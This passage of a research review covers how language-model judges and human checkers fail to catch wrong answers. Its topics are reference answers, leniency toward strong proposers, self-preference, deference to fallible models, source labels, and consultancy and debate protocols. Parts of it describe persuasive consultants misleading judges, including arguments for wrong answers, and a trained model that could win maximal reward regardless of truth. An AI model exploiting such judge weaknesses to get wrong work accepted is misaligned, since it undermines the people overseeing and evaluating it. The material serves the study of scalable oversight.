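| Llama 3.3 70B | Correct | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.73 |
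| Llama 3.3 70B | Wrong | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.69 |
| Phi-4 | Correct | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.67 |
| Phi-4 | Wrong | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.56 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Correct | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.54 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Wrong | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.56 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | Correct | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.43 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | Wrong | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.65 |

Without a reference, every judge agreed less with the graders on questions it had failed, and four of the five were close to chance there. However, the two rows for a judge are not quite comparable, because κ depends on the mix of correct and wrong answers, which differs between the two sets of questions. Comparing the columns within a row avoids this problem. On the questions GPT-4o had failed, the human reference raised its κ from 0.16 to 0.81 for the same answers, so GPT-4o could follow those answers well enough to grade them once it had a correct solution to compare them with.

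The researchers also gave the judges wrong references, which people had made by editing the correct ones to change the final answer. On questions GPT-4o had answered correctly, κ across the five judges was 0.69 with the human reference and 0.46 with none. With a wrong reference it dropped to 0.21, and the judges rejected many more correct answers. A reference taken from an unrelated question did not have this effect (κ = 0.50).

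Planting a wrong reference in the judge's prompt causes the same kind of error as the judge's own botched solution does in the cases that Zhou and colleagues describe. The experiment may exaggerate the effect, though, because a judge given a reference is supposed to grade by it, so it is following instructions when it rejects every answer that differs. A solution that the judge has just worked out for itself may influence its verdict less. A few judges even recognized that the planted reference was wrong and overruled it.

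Who writes the references seems to matter little as long as they are correct. References written by GPT-4o and verified by people gave a κ of 0.61, not far below the 0.69 for human-written ones. This does not help when nobody available can verify the answer.

### Accepting wrong answers from strong proposers

False acceptance depended much more on the proposer. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong answers from Llama 3.1 8B but only 17% of those from Qwen3-32B. Zhou and colleagues found that judges rejected fewer wrong answers as proposers got stronger in all three subject areas, and that this held for nearly every judge. The share of correct answers that judges accepted (TPR) was high for most pairings and rose slightly with stronger proposers.

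Stronger proposers tend to fail on harder questions, which could have distorted the comparison. The researchers prevented this by using only questions that every proposer had answered wrongly at least once, and by drawing one wrong answer per proposer at random for each question. They repeated the draw eight times and averaged the results.

They attribute the fall in TNR to the kind of mistake that strong models make. A weak model often contradicts itself or makes arithmetic errors, which a judge can spot without knowing the answer. A strong model is more likely to overlook a case early on and then reason correctly from there, so the only flaw is the missing case, which is harder to spot.

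One problem illustrates both. Paul and Jesse each pick a number at random from the first six primes, and the question is how likely the sum is to be even. The sum is even if both pick odd primes (25 of the 36 combinations) or both pick 2 (one combination), so the answer is 26/36, or 13/18.

Llama 3.1 8B listed the cases correctly but then added up all of them, including the ones it had just identified as odd, and gave a probability of 1. Qwen2.5-72B, as judge, caught the contradiction and worked out 13/18 itself. GPT-4o left out the case where both players pick 2 but made no other error, and got 25/36. The same judge accepted this answer and repeated GPT-4o's claim that both numbers had to be odd.

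The judge's verdict on the first answer showed that it could solve this problem, but for the second answer it followed the proposer's reasoning. Re-solving the problem would have led it to the right verdict here. The two mechanisms therefore cause opposite errors, since a judge that relies on its own solution rejects correct answers it cannot reproduce, but misses whatever the proposer left out if it follows the proposer's reasoning instead.

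To test whether stronger models make fewer visible slips, the researchers had GPT-4.1-mini check 98,782 wrong answers for self-contradictions, basic mathematical errors and missing final answers. These slips became rarer as proposers became stronger. This fits their explanation, but it is a correlation across 15 proposers. They did not test whether adding slips to otherwise identical answers changed the judge's verdict.

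When Zhou and colleagues prompted Qwen2.5-72B to solve the question before judging, its TNR still fell as proposers became stronger. But the prompt already contained the proposer's answer, so the judge's solution was hardly independent. Krumdick and colleagues ran a fairer test by giving judges, as a reference, their own answers, written without seeing anyone else's. The results were mixed when judges graded one answer at a time. When they chose between a correct and a wrong answer, their own solutions helped all five judges on questions they had answered correctly (Phi-4's κ, for example, rose from 0.67 to 0.88), but helped none of them on questions they had answered incorrectly.

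### Is this agreement bias?

The judge rejected 17% of Qwen3-32B's wrong answers and 68% of Llama's, possibly because the stronger model's mistakes are more convincing rather than because the judge defers to it. In signal-detection terms, if the judge's threshold and the spread of impressions are the same for both proposers, the lower TNR means that Qwen3-32B's wrong answers look more correct than Llama's by about 1.4 standard deviations (z(0.83) − z(0.32) = 0.95 + 0.47). If a strong proposer's correct answers also look somewhat better, TPR will rise slightly, as it did.

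This counts as agreement bias if the judge could have checked the answer. Qwen2.5-72B had shown that it could find the missing case in the primes problem, so its error there counts. When a problem is beyond the judge's ability, a low TNR may only mean that the judge couldn't find the errors.

Faulty answer keys could also produce some of the effect. A strong model's "wrong" answers are more likely than a weak model's to be correct answers that the key or checking software failed to recognize. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which 16.4% of a model's supposedly wrong answers proved correct. Zhou and colleagues rechecked apparent failures in mathematics with several programs and two language models, which should catch correct answers rejected for their formatting but not errors in the key. Still, mislabeling cannot plausibly explain the whole drop. Even if the judge accepted every mislabeled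 answer, three-quarters of Qwen3-32B's "wrong" answers would have to be mislabeled to lower the TNR from 0.68 to 0.17.

### When a stronger judge helps

Zhou and colleagues found that a model's balanced accuracy as a judge, averaged over all questions, rises almost linearly with its ability to solve them. Tan and colleagues (2025), whom they cite, had reported a similar correlation for judges that choose between two answers. The case for using a better judge as a remedy is weaker when the questions are split by difficulty.

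The correlation between solving and judging was strongest, above 0.9, on questions of medium difficulty, which the 15 models solved 40% to 50% of the time. A high correlation can still mean only a small improvement in judging. On these mathematics problems, Qwen3-32B solved about 80% and had a balanced accuracy of about 0.75 as a judge, while a model that solved about 50% reached about 0.70.

On harder problems, even that benefit mostly disappeared. On mathematics problems with an average solve rate of 20% to 30%, Qwen3-32B solved about 60% and Qwen2.5-72B about 40%, yet as judges both had a balanced accuracy of about 0.7. In the other two subject areas, balanced accuracy on hard questions was flat however capable the judge was. Zhou and colleagues suggest that a judge must be able to solve most of the questions before more ability improves its judging, and that none of their models reached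 that level on the hardest ones.

Nearly every judge can solve easy questions, by contrast, so solving ability doesn't distinguish better judges from worse ones. Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-32B both solved almost all of the easiest mathematics problems, but their balanced accuracy as judges differed by about 0.1. The difference probably comes from how well they notice subtle mistakes in someone else's solution. A developer choosing a judge for easy questions would therefore learn little from how well the candidates solve them.

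*Rethinking LLMs as Verifiers* (ICLR 2026) reports that models are often less accurate at checking answers than at solving the same tasks, across multiple-choice questions, programming and multi-step problems. This conflicts with the hope that judging takes less ability than answering, but the two accuracies are hard to compare because random guessing gets half of all verdicts right and solves almost no open-ended problems. In results from Zhou and colleagues, Qwen3-32B judged less accurately than it solved on medium mathematics problems (0.75 against 0.80) but more accurately on harder ones (0.7 against 0.6).

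A strong judge also has less advantage over a weak one when the proposer is strong. Zhou and colleagues used GPT-4o and the much weaker Qwen2.5-7B to judge answers, discarded the ones each judge rejected, and measured how much this raised accuracy. The difference between the two judges shrank as proposers became stronger, because neither caught many of the strong proposers' mistakes. Filtering a strong proposer's answers raised accuracy by at most about 10 percentage points. On reasoning problems answered by the strongest proposer, both judges rejected fewer than half of the wrong answers (a TNR below 0.5), and Qwen2.5-7B rejected more of them than GPT-4o did.

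TNR strongly affects how much the judge improves accuracy. Suppose a proposer is right 70% of the time and the judge accepts 95% of its correct answers. With a TNR of 0.68, about 87% of the accepted answers are correct, a gain of 17 points. The gain falls to three points, or about 73% correct, with a TNR of 0.17.

Weaker proposers therefore gain the most from a judge. On 181 moderately easy mathematics problems, Gemma 2 9B trailed the larger Gemma 2 27B by 10.3 points. After GPT-4o filtered both models' answers, the gap narrowed to 2.5 points. These results are useful to developers who want to save money on proposers, but less so for supervising a model stronger than any available judge.

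### Reasoning models and larger judges

Most of the judges in this experiment wrote only a short explanation before the verdict. Zhou and colleagues repeated the experiment with the "thinking" versions of Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, which reason at length first. Like the other judges, these accepted more correct answers on easier questions, and their TNR fell when proposers were stronger, though apparently not as low. Their TNR also rose as questions became easier, a trend the other judges had not shown. Extended reasoning seems to help a judge find mistakes in problems it can handle.

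The two main trends in mathematics, a higher TPR on easier problems and a lower TNR with stronger proposers, also appeared with a much larger judge, Qwen3-235B. A third prompt, which told the judge to grade the solution step by step as a mathematics teacher would, did not change these trends.

All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and proposers and judges have both improved a lot since. A TNR of 0.17 describes one judge facing one proposer and should not serve as an estimate for the models of late 2026. More recent work points in the same direction. Elasky and colleagues found a low TNR under consultancy in their programming pairing, although their judge also read an argument for the answer.

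### Mistakes that judge and proposer share

The formula for a re-solving judge depends on m, the chance that the judge and proposer make the same mistake. The table gives a few hypothetical values.

| Judge solves | Chance of the same wrong answer | TPR | TNR | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| 50% | 10% | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.45 |
| 50% | 60% | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| 20% | 10% | 0.20 | 0.92 | 0.12 |
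| 20% | 60% | 0.20 | 0.52 | −0.28 |

When a judge checks an answer by solving the question itself, mistakes it shares with the proposer make it accept more wrong answers but not more correct ones. In the extreme case, a model judges its own answers and always solves a question the same way. Every answer then matches, so its TPR is 1 and its TNR is 0. A judge that accepts every answer without reading it would have the same rates, even though this judge works through each question and does not defer to the proposer.

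*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) measured a closely related bias, judges' preference for their own answers. Each of eleven models compared its own answer with an answer from one of seven other models, without labels and in both orders. When Qwen2.5-72B's answer was wrong and the other model's was right, Qwen2.5-72B still preferred its own 86% of the time on 500 mathematics problems and 73% of the time on a test of general knowledge. Stronger models tended to make this error more often than weaker ones.

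Yet most of Qwen2.5-72B's preference for itself was justified. Among the math problems that exactly one of the two models had solved, 96.6% of its choices in its own favor were correct, because it was usually the one that had solved the problem. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) criticizes early studies of self-preference on the same grounds, since a model that is always better than its rival will prefer its own answers every time and be right to do so. The 86% figure avoids this problem because it covers only cases where the model was wrong. But it doesn't show that the model prefers familiar prose, because a judge that solves the problem again will probably repeat its mistake and find that its own answer matches.

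Chen and colleagues also report that models which solve more problems are better judges, with correlations between 0.71 and 0.90 on three benchmarks. Part of this correlation follows from their design, because one of the two answers was always the judge's own. A judge that always chose its own answer would be right on exactly the contested problems it had solved, so its accuracy would rise with its solving ability even if it never read the other answer. Zhou and colleagues provide better evidence on this point because their judges assessed single answers from all 15 models. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, longer reasoning before the verdict made judges less likely to favor their own wrong answers.

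Krumdick and colleagues found that judges grading one answer at a time also accepted a larger share of wrong answers when the answers were their own. The difference was greatest when the judges had no reference answer or had their own answer as the reference. A human-written reference reduced the difference.

In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) studied 37 models on nine benchmarks, comparing how models judge their own answers, those of other models in their family, and those of models from other families. They measured how much accuracy improves if the proposer keeps trying until the judge accepts an answer. The improvement was smallest when models judged themselves and largest across families, and it shrank as the proposer's and judge's answers became more alike. Models that were better at solving problems accepted more wrong answers from themselves and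 their own family, but slightly fewer from other families.

Shared mistakes would produce these results, but proposer strength could also produce some of them. When a model judges itself, a better judge always faces a better proposer. Its false acceptances would therefore rise with its ability even without shared blind spots, because strong proposers make mistakes that are hard to see. The same applies, less strictly, within a family whose members are all strong. Similarity between answers is also an imperfect guide to shared mistakes, because two models that are usually right will usually agree.

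Lu and colleagues suggest that another reason self-judging gains so little is that some models already check their work while solving. They searched for phrases such as "let me check" and found signs of this in 96% of Qwen3's answers and 73% of those by DeepSeek's models, compared with 1% to 2% for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. If a model has already corrected the mistakes it can recognize, those left in its answer are mainly ones it can't, so asking it to check again will find few of them.

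An experimenter could separate the effect of shared mistakes from that of proposer strength by giving the same wrong answers from one proposer to judges of equal solving ability, some from the proposer's model family and some from other families. If the related judges accept more of these answers, proposer strength cannot explain the difference.

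## The judge's belief that the proposer is usually right

Zhou and colleagues told their judges only that each answer came from "an AI assistant". Outside such experiments, a judge often knows which model wrote an answer and how often that model has been right before. A good record is, up to a point, a sound reason to accept answers the judge cannot check.

### When deference is rational

Suppose a fraction p of the proposer's answers to similar questions are correct. The judge examines one answer and finds some evidence, such as a step that looks suspicious. The likelihood ratio L is the probability of finding that evidence in a correct answer divided by the probability of finding it in a wrong one. An L of 1 tells the judge nothing, and an L below 1 counts against the answer. By Bayes' rule, the odds that the answer is correct are pL/(1 − p). Accepting then has a lower expected cost than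 rejecting when

pL/(1 − p) > (cost of a false acceptance)/(cost of a false rejection)

If the two errors are equally bad, the judge should reject only when L is below (1 − p)/p. This threshold is 0.67 for a proposer that is right 60% of the time and about 0.05 for one that is right 95% of the time. If a suspicious step turns up three times as often in wrong answers as in correct ones, L is 1/3. The chance that the answer is correct then falls to 33% with the weaker proposer, so the judge should reject it, but is still 86% with the stronger one, so the judge should accept it.

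In the signal-detection model, when both kinds of error count equally, the threshold c = −ln[p/(1 − p)]/d′ gives the fewest errors. The table applies this rule to a judge of fixed ability (d′ = 1.08, as in the earlier examples).

| Proposer is right | Judge rejects when L is below | TPR | TNR | J | Judge's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 0.705 | 0.705 | 0.41 | 70.5% |
| 60% | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.57 | 0.39 | 71.8% |
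| 75% | 0.33 | 0.94 | 0.32 | 0.26 | 78.4% |
| 95% | 0.05 | 0.999 | 0.014 | 0.01 | 95.0% |

The judge is equally good at telling right answers from wrong ones in every row. With the strongest proposer, though, it catches only about one wrong answer in 70, and its accuracy is almost the same as if it accepted everything. A judge whose evidence never pushes L below 0.05 would accept every answer.

Maximizing accuracy can therefore require a low TNR. When 92.5% of answers are correct, as in the code-feedback study by Jain and colleagues, a judge with this d′ makes the fewest errors at a c of −2.33. The illustrative lenient judge in the earlier comparison had a c of −1.21, so it was too strict to maximize accuracy.

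A developer who wants the judge to find mistakes has to penalize false acceptances more than false rejections. If the penalty is ten times as large, the judge should reject an answer from a proposer that is right 95% of the time whenever L is below 0.53. Asking the judge for a probability instead of a verdict also helps, because it separates an answer rated at 86% from one rated at 99%.

Deference becomes a bias when the judge overestimates p or misreads its evidence. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, discuss a form of each. Automation bias is the tendency to assume that a machine's solution is correct and to pay too little attention to contrary information. Confirmation bias is the more general tendency to favor information that supports existing beliefs. In the formula, a judge with confirmation bias sets L too high because p is high, and so counts the proposer's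 record twice.

### Chatting with a model that is right three times in four

Recchia and colleagues tested how people treat a model they know is fallible. In their first study, 192 online participants each answered four two-choice questions, one each on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Participants estimated how likely each answer was, chatted with GPT-3.5 about the question, and then revised their estimate. They typically spent about seven minutes on a question and could not consult other sources. The researchers told participants that the model was right most of the time but not always. They had asked GPT-3.5 every question beforehand, and it had guessed correctly on exactly three of the four questions each participant received.

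The probability participants assigned to the model's guess rose from 0.53 to 0.81. Their accuracy also rose, from 0.55 to 0.71, but the model alone scored 0.75, a statistically significant difference.

Participants' log-odds (the natural logarithm of the odds) for the model's guess rose by 1.51 when the guess was right and by 0.80 when it was wrong. Rational deference would produce similar figures. Someone who knew that the model was right 75% of the time, and learned nothing else from the chat, should raise their log-odds by ln 3, or 1.10, in both cases. Participants moved 0.41 further than that toward right guesses and 0.30 less toward wrong ones, as they would if the chat gave them weak but valid evidence. The comparison is rough because nobody told participants the 75% figure.

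In the published counts, participants overruled the model in 72 of the 192 cases where its guess was wrong, a TNR of 0.375. Given their overall accuracy, they must have sided with it in about 82% of the cases where it was right, which gives a J of about 0.20. A participant who always followed the model would have had a higher accuracy, 0.75, but a J of 0.

Participants lost accuracy because they overruled the model on weak grounds. The model was wrong in only 41% of the roughly 175 cases where they did not side with it. Measured by accuracy alone, they deferred too little, although their disagreements contained some information about where the model was wrong.

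Some of that information came from the model itself. In 20 of the 72 cases, GPT-3.5 supported the correct answer during the chat despite its earlier wrong guess. In 40 others, participants noticed contradictions in the model's replies, used the replies to work out the answer, or did both. Recchia and colleagues warn that looking for contradictions would not work on a model whose mistakes are consistent with one another.

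Before chatting, half the participants also read an argument GPT-3.5 wrote for each of the two answers. These participants moved toward the model's guess by 1.07 on average, compared with 1.60 for the others, and they were more accurate when the guess was wrong. But the arguments did not significantly raise overall accuracy (0.73 with them, 0.69 without) or the probability that participants gave to the correct answer. They also did not significantly widen the gap between how far participants moved toward right guesses and how far they moved toward wrong ones.

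Lower trust alone could explain the gain on wrong guesses, since judges who trust the model less will overrule more of its mistakes. Lower trust should also make judges less accurate when the model is right. Kenton and colleagues had found such a loss with AI judges, but Recchia and colleagues did not find one, so a small improvement in judgment remains possible.

The arguments made people's stated probabilities worse. The Brier score, an average squared error, so lower is better, was 0.376 with the arguments and 0.329 without them. Recchia and colleagues explain that people who had not read the arguments deferred more confidently to the model, which improved their score because the model was usually right.

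### Why an earlier study looked more hopeful

Bowman and colleagues found in 2022 that people chatting with an assistant did better than the assistant alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalyzed those transcripts and found that longer conversations were associated with worse results on the exam questions. Participants sent an average of 4.5 messages when their final answer was right and 5.6 when it was wrong. In a repeat of the experiment with a stronger model, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8.

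They suggest that participants answered the questions they already knew and deferred to the model on the rest. This can make their combined accuracy higher than the model's even if no one notices the model's mistakes. If a person knows 20% of the answers and the model is right 70% of the time, both on those questions and on the rest, together they score 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.7, or 76%. With a model that is right 95% of the time, they score 96%, so the gain over the model shrinks from six points to one.

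The message counts fit this explanation but do not establish it, because people may simply talk longer about harder questions. The explanation also does not cover the story questions, whose answers participants could not have known in advance. On those questions, the number of messages was unrelated to accuracy.

### Research that raised confidence in wrong answers

The second study gave people more time and access to the web. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers each worked through 48 questions for $17.50 a question. For each question, they stated a probability, read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, stated a new probability, and then searched the web for about 20 minutes before giving a final one. GPT-4 was right on 36 of the 48 questions. One group also received research questions that GPT-4 had written to help people check its answer.

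People who saw GPT-4's answers averaged 0.74 accuracy without the research questions and 0.73 with them, no better than the 0.75 they would have scored by always following GPT-4. Ten other people, who searched the web without seeing any AI answer, also averaged 0.73, but their scores had a standard deviation of 0.12, compared with 0.04 without the research questions and 0.06 with them for those who saw GPT-4's answers. Two of the ten scored 0.90 and 0.88, higher than all 106 people who saw GPT-4's answers, and another two scored only 0.50 and 0.58. Widespread deference to GPT-4 would narrow the spread, since everyone who always followed it would get the same score.

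Between reading GPT-4's answer and finishing their research, participants roughly doubled the odds they gave to the correct answer (a factor of 2.17, and somewhat less in the group with research questions). But on the questions GPT-4 answered wrongly, the research made them more confident in its wrong answer. This happened even in a second wave of participants, who earned a $15 bonus for almost every correct answer. Over the whole process, participants' log-odds moved toward GPT-4's answer by 0.72 less when it was wrong than when it was right.

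Rational deference does not easily explain why participants' confidence in wrong answers rose during their research. They had already seen GPT-4's answer and could have taken its track record into account before they began searching. If people weigh evidence correctly, the evidence they gather about a wrong answer should not, on average, raise their log-odds that it is right. Recchia and colleagues attribute the rise to confirmation bias. The main reason for doubt is that only 12 questions had wrong answers, and the web may have been misleading on some of them.

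The participants' explanations support the diagnosis. *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026), the conference version of the work, quotes one participant who became more confident after finding "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI". Finding nothing is weak evidence that an answer is correct if the search would probably have missed a mistake anyway. If a search exposes one wrong answer in five and never casts doubt on a correct one, finding nothing gives an L of 1/0.8, or 1.25, which should raise confidence from 75% to only 79%. Another participant relied on the model's record, saying that "more often than not, AI is correct".

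GPT-4's research questions did not solve this. When GPT-4's answer was wrong, experts thought that only 39% of its questions would lead a non-expert toward the truth. People who received the questions moved as far toward wrong answers as people who did not, and moved less toward right answers.

Expert judges might do better than these participants, most of whom had no background in the subjects. But Recchia and colleagues point out that the problem could also arise when the judge hasn't seen the model's answer, because a judge may guess what a capable model would say and start out believing it.

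### The same answer under a different label

If a judge's opinion of the source affects its verdict, changing the label that names an answer's source should also change the verdict. Some response to the label is rational, because a truthful label is evidence about p, the probability that the proposer is right. Raising p from 0.6 to 0.95 adds about 2.5 to the judge's log-odds that an answer is correct, whether or not it is.

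By contrast, *Label Over Logic?* (Nahar, Tripto and colleagues, 2026), the clearest test on people, found that they rated fallacious news comments as more logical when the comments were labeled as human-written. The 505 participants rated the logic of each comment on a five-point scale. Half the comments contained a fallacy, such as defending a practice only because it is traditional. Fallacious comments averaged 3.35 when labeled as human-written, 2.53 when labeled as AI-written, and 2.40 with no label. Sound comments received similar ratings under every label.

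The human label seems to have made people look less hard for flaws. If it had simply raised their trust, they should have judged the sound comments more favorably too. Participants who saw a label crediting a human, with or without AI assistance, also finished about three minutes sooner than the rest. In a judge, the same effect would mean more false acceptances with no gain in true positive rate.

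The labels barely changed how three AI judges (GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5) rated the same comments. *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (2025) likewise reports that crediting a statement to a person or to a language model changed AI judges' agreement with it by less than one percentage point.

Labels matter more when AI judges choose between two texts. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) gave six models pairs of texts, one labeled as human and the other as AI-written, and then swapped the labels. For factual explanations, the swap shifted the rate at which four of the judges chose the first text by 6 or 7 points. For short stories, the shift reached 45 points for Gemma 3 27B. An "expert" label had a stronger effect than a "human" one. When GPT-4o compared factual explanations, swapping "expert"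 and "unknown source" shifted its rate by 18 points, while swapping "human" and "unknown source" shifted it by 7. The judges' written reasons mentioned these labels in no more than 2% of cases, so a developer who read only the reasons would miss the effect.

A judge can also behave differently when it sees a well-known model's name instead of an alias, an effect that *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) lists as "compassion fade". In *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations*, Saraf, Rezvani Boroujeni and colleagues (2025) had ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude models choose the best of three blog posts, one by each of them. Claude chose its own posts 60% of the time when they were labeled correctly and 18% of the time when they were labeled as Gemini's. Ratings of individual posts changed much less, by at most 12 percentage points. The experiment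 used only 30 posts, none of which was correct or incorrect, so it reveals little about how a judge would treat a doubtful proof from a model with a good reputation.

AI judges tend to be harsher on work labeled as coming from another, unnamed model. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had ten models rate sets of story ideas on a seven-point scale. The same sets scored 0.43 points higher when labeled "your own selection" than when labeled as the work of "another language model". Eight of the ten judges gave lower scores under the second label than with no label. This harshness would work against agreement bias, but Chae and colleagues leave open whether it appears when answers can be checked.

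A label alone can therefore change a verdict, but none of these experiments varied whether judges were told that the same right-or-wrong answer came from a strong model or a weak one. Recchia and colleagues told every participant that the model was right most of the time, so they did not vary its reputation either. These studies don't measure how much of a human or AI judge's leniency comes from believing that the proposer is strong.

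## What a one-sided argument does to the verdict

A proposer's record can sway a judge before the judge reads any argument. When the proposer also defends its answer, the judge has reasons to weigh too, but the proposer has chosen all of them. Researchers study this setup, called consultancy, usually over several rounds in which the judge can question the proposer, or "consultant".

Supporting passages that a consultant selects are weaker evidence than passages drawn at random. Suppose ten passages in a story bear on a question, and seven of them support the consultant's answer if it is correct, but only three do if it is wrong. Three passages drawn at random would be 35 times as likely to all support the answer if it is correct as if it is wrong, so a judge who started at 50% confidence in the answer should move to 97%. But a consultant who chooses which passages to quote can find three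 supporting ones in either case, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the judge should stay at 50%. A judge who treats the selected passages as a random sample will agree with the consultant far too readily.

In this example, the judge could check the answer by asking for a fourth supporting passage, which exists only if the answer is correct. But real judges don't know how many passages to expect, and a skilled consultant can make a neutral passage look like support.

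### Who picks the side

In assigned consultancy, the researchers either choose the consultant's side at random or run every question twice, once for each answer, so the consultant argues for the truth half the time. In open consultancy, the consultant chooses which answer to defend. A judge who blindly agrees with the consultant will therefore get very different results in the two designs.

| | Assigned consultancy | Open consultancy |
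|---|---|---|
| Share of arguments that defend a correct answer | 50% | The consultant's own accuracy, g |
| Judge's accuracy | (TPR + TNR)/2 | g × TPR + (1 − g) × TNR |
| Accuracy of a judge that always agrees | 50% | g |

When sides are assigned, accuracy equals balanced accuracy, and Youden's J is twice the accuracy minus 1. Agreeing more often raises a judge's accuracy only if its agreement rises more for correct answers than for wrong ones.

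In open consultancy, a rational judge should treat the consultant's choice of side as evidence even before reading the argument, since a consultant that is usually right usually picks the right side. In assigned consultancy, the side carries no information, so any lean toward the consultant has to come from the argument or the judge's own view of the question.

### People misled by skilled consultants

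Michael and colleagues tested assigned consultancy with human consultants, most of them from New York University's debate team. The judges had not read the story. They could question the consultant for as long as they liked, though each round slightly lowered their score, and they learned the correct answer after each session.

Judges were right in 74% of the 96 human consultancies. Consultants who argued for the wrong answer deceived them 40% of the time, which is a true negative rate (TNR) of 0.60. If consultants argued for the right and wrong answers equally often, the judges' true positive rate (TPR) was about 0.88. In 52% of the sessions that ended in a wrong verdict, the judge had failed to get key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. Some judges drew out the right passage by careful questioning, but they had to suspect it existed, because no opponent could point to it.

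The judges were also overconfident. Their score was the base-2 logarithm of the probability they gave to the correct answer, minus 0.05 for each extra round. A judge who stated 50% at the start and stopped would score −1, but judges of human consultancies averaged −1.24. The penalty for extra rounds accounts for most of the difference, but even without it the judges did no better than if they had answered 50% every time, because their confident mistakes cancelled out the gains from their correct verdicts.

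GPT-4 misled judges much less often than the human consultants did. Judges were right 80% of the time overall, and they did better when GPT-4 argued for the wrong answer (87%) than for the correct one (74%), so they leaned against the consultant rather than toward agreeing with it. Michael and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 lied badly enough for judges to catch it, but that judges who caught no lie still could not be sure it was honest. GPT-4 also quoted much less of the story than the human consultants did, and it often repeated itself. These weaknesses of a 2023 model are a poor guide to the models of late 2026, but the finding that the more skilled human consultants made judges less accurate still applies.

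The comparison has a flaw, because the researchers added the consultancy sessions and the AI consultants partway through the project, and the mix of participants changed over those months. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, a later study of claims about COVID-19, found a similar effect on confidence when it compared 448 consultancies with 448 debates. Among judges with mainstream views who were wrong both before and after the session, consultancy raised confidence about twice as much as debate did (20.0% against 9.9%). Judges with skeptical views changed their beliefs in similar ways under both protocols.

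### More persuasive consultants, less accurate judges

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, varied a consultant's skill directly. They used the same kind of story questions, with language models as the consultants and many of the judges. To make a consultant more persuasive, they had it write up to 32 versions of each argument and kept the one that a second model, which had not seen the story, rated most convincing. Each consultant argued once for the correct answer and once for the wrong one.

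As the consultants became more persuasive, judges agreed with them more often and were right less often. Their arguments for wrong answers improved more than their arguments for correct ones. Khan and colleagues suggest that earlier training had made the models good at defending correct answers, which left more room for improvement on wrong ones.

The table gives judges' accuracy under assigned consultancy and under debate. In Khan and colleagues' experiments, GPT-4-Turbo wrote the arguments, each chosen as the best of 16.

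| Study | Who argued | Who judged | Consultancy | J under consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | People | 74% | 0.48 | 84% |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | People | 80% | 0.60 | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | People | 78% | 0.56 | 88% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | AI model | 54% | 0.08 | 76% |

In the study by Khan and colleagues, people were right 60% of the time without any argument, and the AI judge was right 48% of the time. A consultant therefore gave people much useful information but the AI judge very little.

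Part of the fall in accuracy follows arithmetically from how often the consultant persuades the judge. If the consultant argues for the correct answer half the time and always persuades the judge, the judge is right half the time. If the consultant persuades the judge 80% of the time overall, accuracy can be at most 70%. The fall also does not prove that the judge became worse at telling good arguments from bad ones. If a judge accepts 80% of the arguments for correct answers and 50% of those for wrong ones, and a more persuasive consultant raises these rates to 95% and 79%, accuracy drops from 65% to 58%. But d′, the signal-detection measure of how well the judge separates the two kinds of argument, is 0.84 in both cases, because the consultant has made all the arguments more persuasive relative to the judge's threshold. The extra false acceptances do the same harm to anyone who acts on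 the verdicts, whether or not the judge has become worse at telling the arguments apart.

Several further tests show what made the AI judge lean:

- Free prose helped the wrong side. A tool marked which quotations really appeared in the story. The judge was most accurate when it saw only quotations and least accurate when it saw only arguments. With both, it did worse than with quotations alone.
- The judge sometimes believed quotations that the tool had marked as unverified, despite instructions not to trust them.
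- Taking a majority vote over repeated judgments raised accuracy by four points in debate but lowered it by up to half a point in consultancy. Voting removes random slips, and it cannot help where the judge usually makes the same mistake.
- Replacing the judge with a stronger model made a clear difference in debate and very little in consultancy.

More rounds of questioning helped somewhat, because consultants defending the wrong answer became less persuasive as the rounds went on. With human judges, the most common source of error in consultancy was the judge's failure to extract the key quotations from a consultant defending the wrong answer, a problem Michael and colleagues had already found.

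### Training a consultant that picks its own side

*Open consultancy* (Roger, 2024) argues that rewarding a model for persuasion can work even if persuasive consultants mislead judges, provided that the model chooses which answer to defend. The model picks an answer and justifies it, and its reward is the probability that a weaker judge gives to that answer being correct. After training, the developer takes the model's answer as final and no longer needs the judge.

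Let c<sub>c</sub> be how convincing the judge finds the model's best case for the correct answer, and c<sub>i</sub> how convincing it finds the best case for the incorrect one. A model that has accurate estimates of both and maximizes reward will pick the correct answer whenever c<sub>c</sub> > c<sub>i</sub>. This holds even for a model that tends to deceive, because deception would lower its reward and training would weaken that tendency.

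A general lean toward acceptance is harmless here if it raises c<sub>c</sub> and c<sub>i</sub> equally, since only their order matters. It becomes a problem when the judge gives nearly full marks to everything, because the difference in reward then vanishes. Roger warns that this could happen if the judge learns how often the trained model is right and comes to trust it completely. The model would then earn the maximum reward whatever it said. The judge should therefore ignore the fact that the model chose its side and score each argument as if someone had assigned the side, although a judge aiming only for accuracy should take that choice into account.

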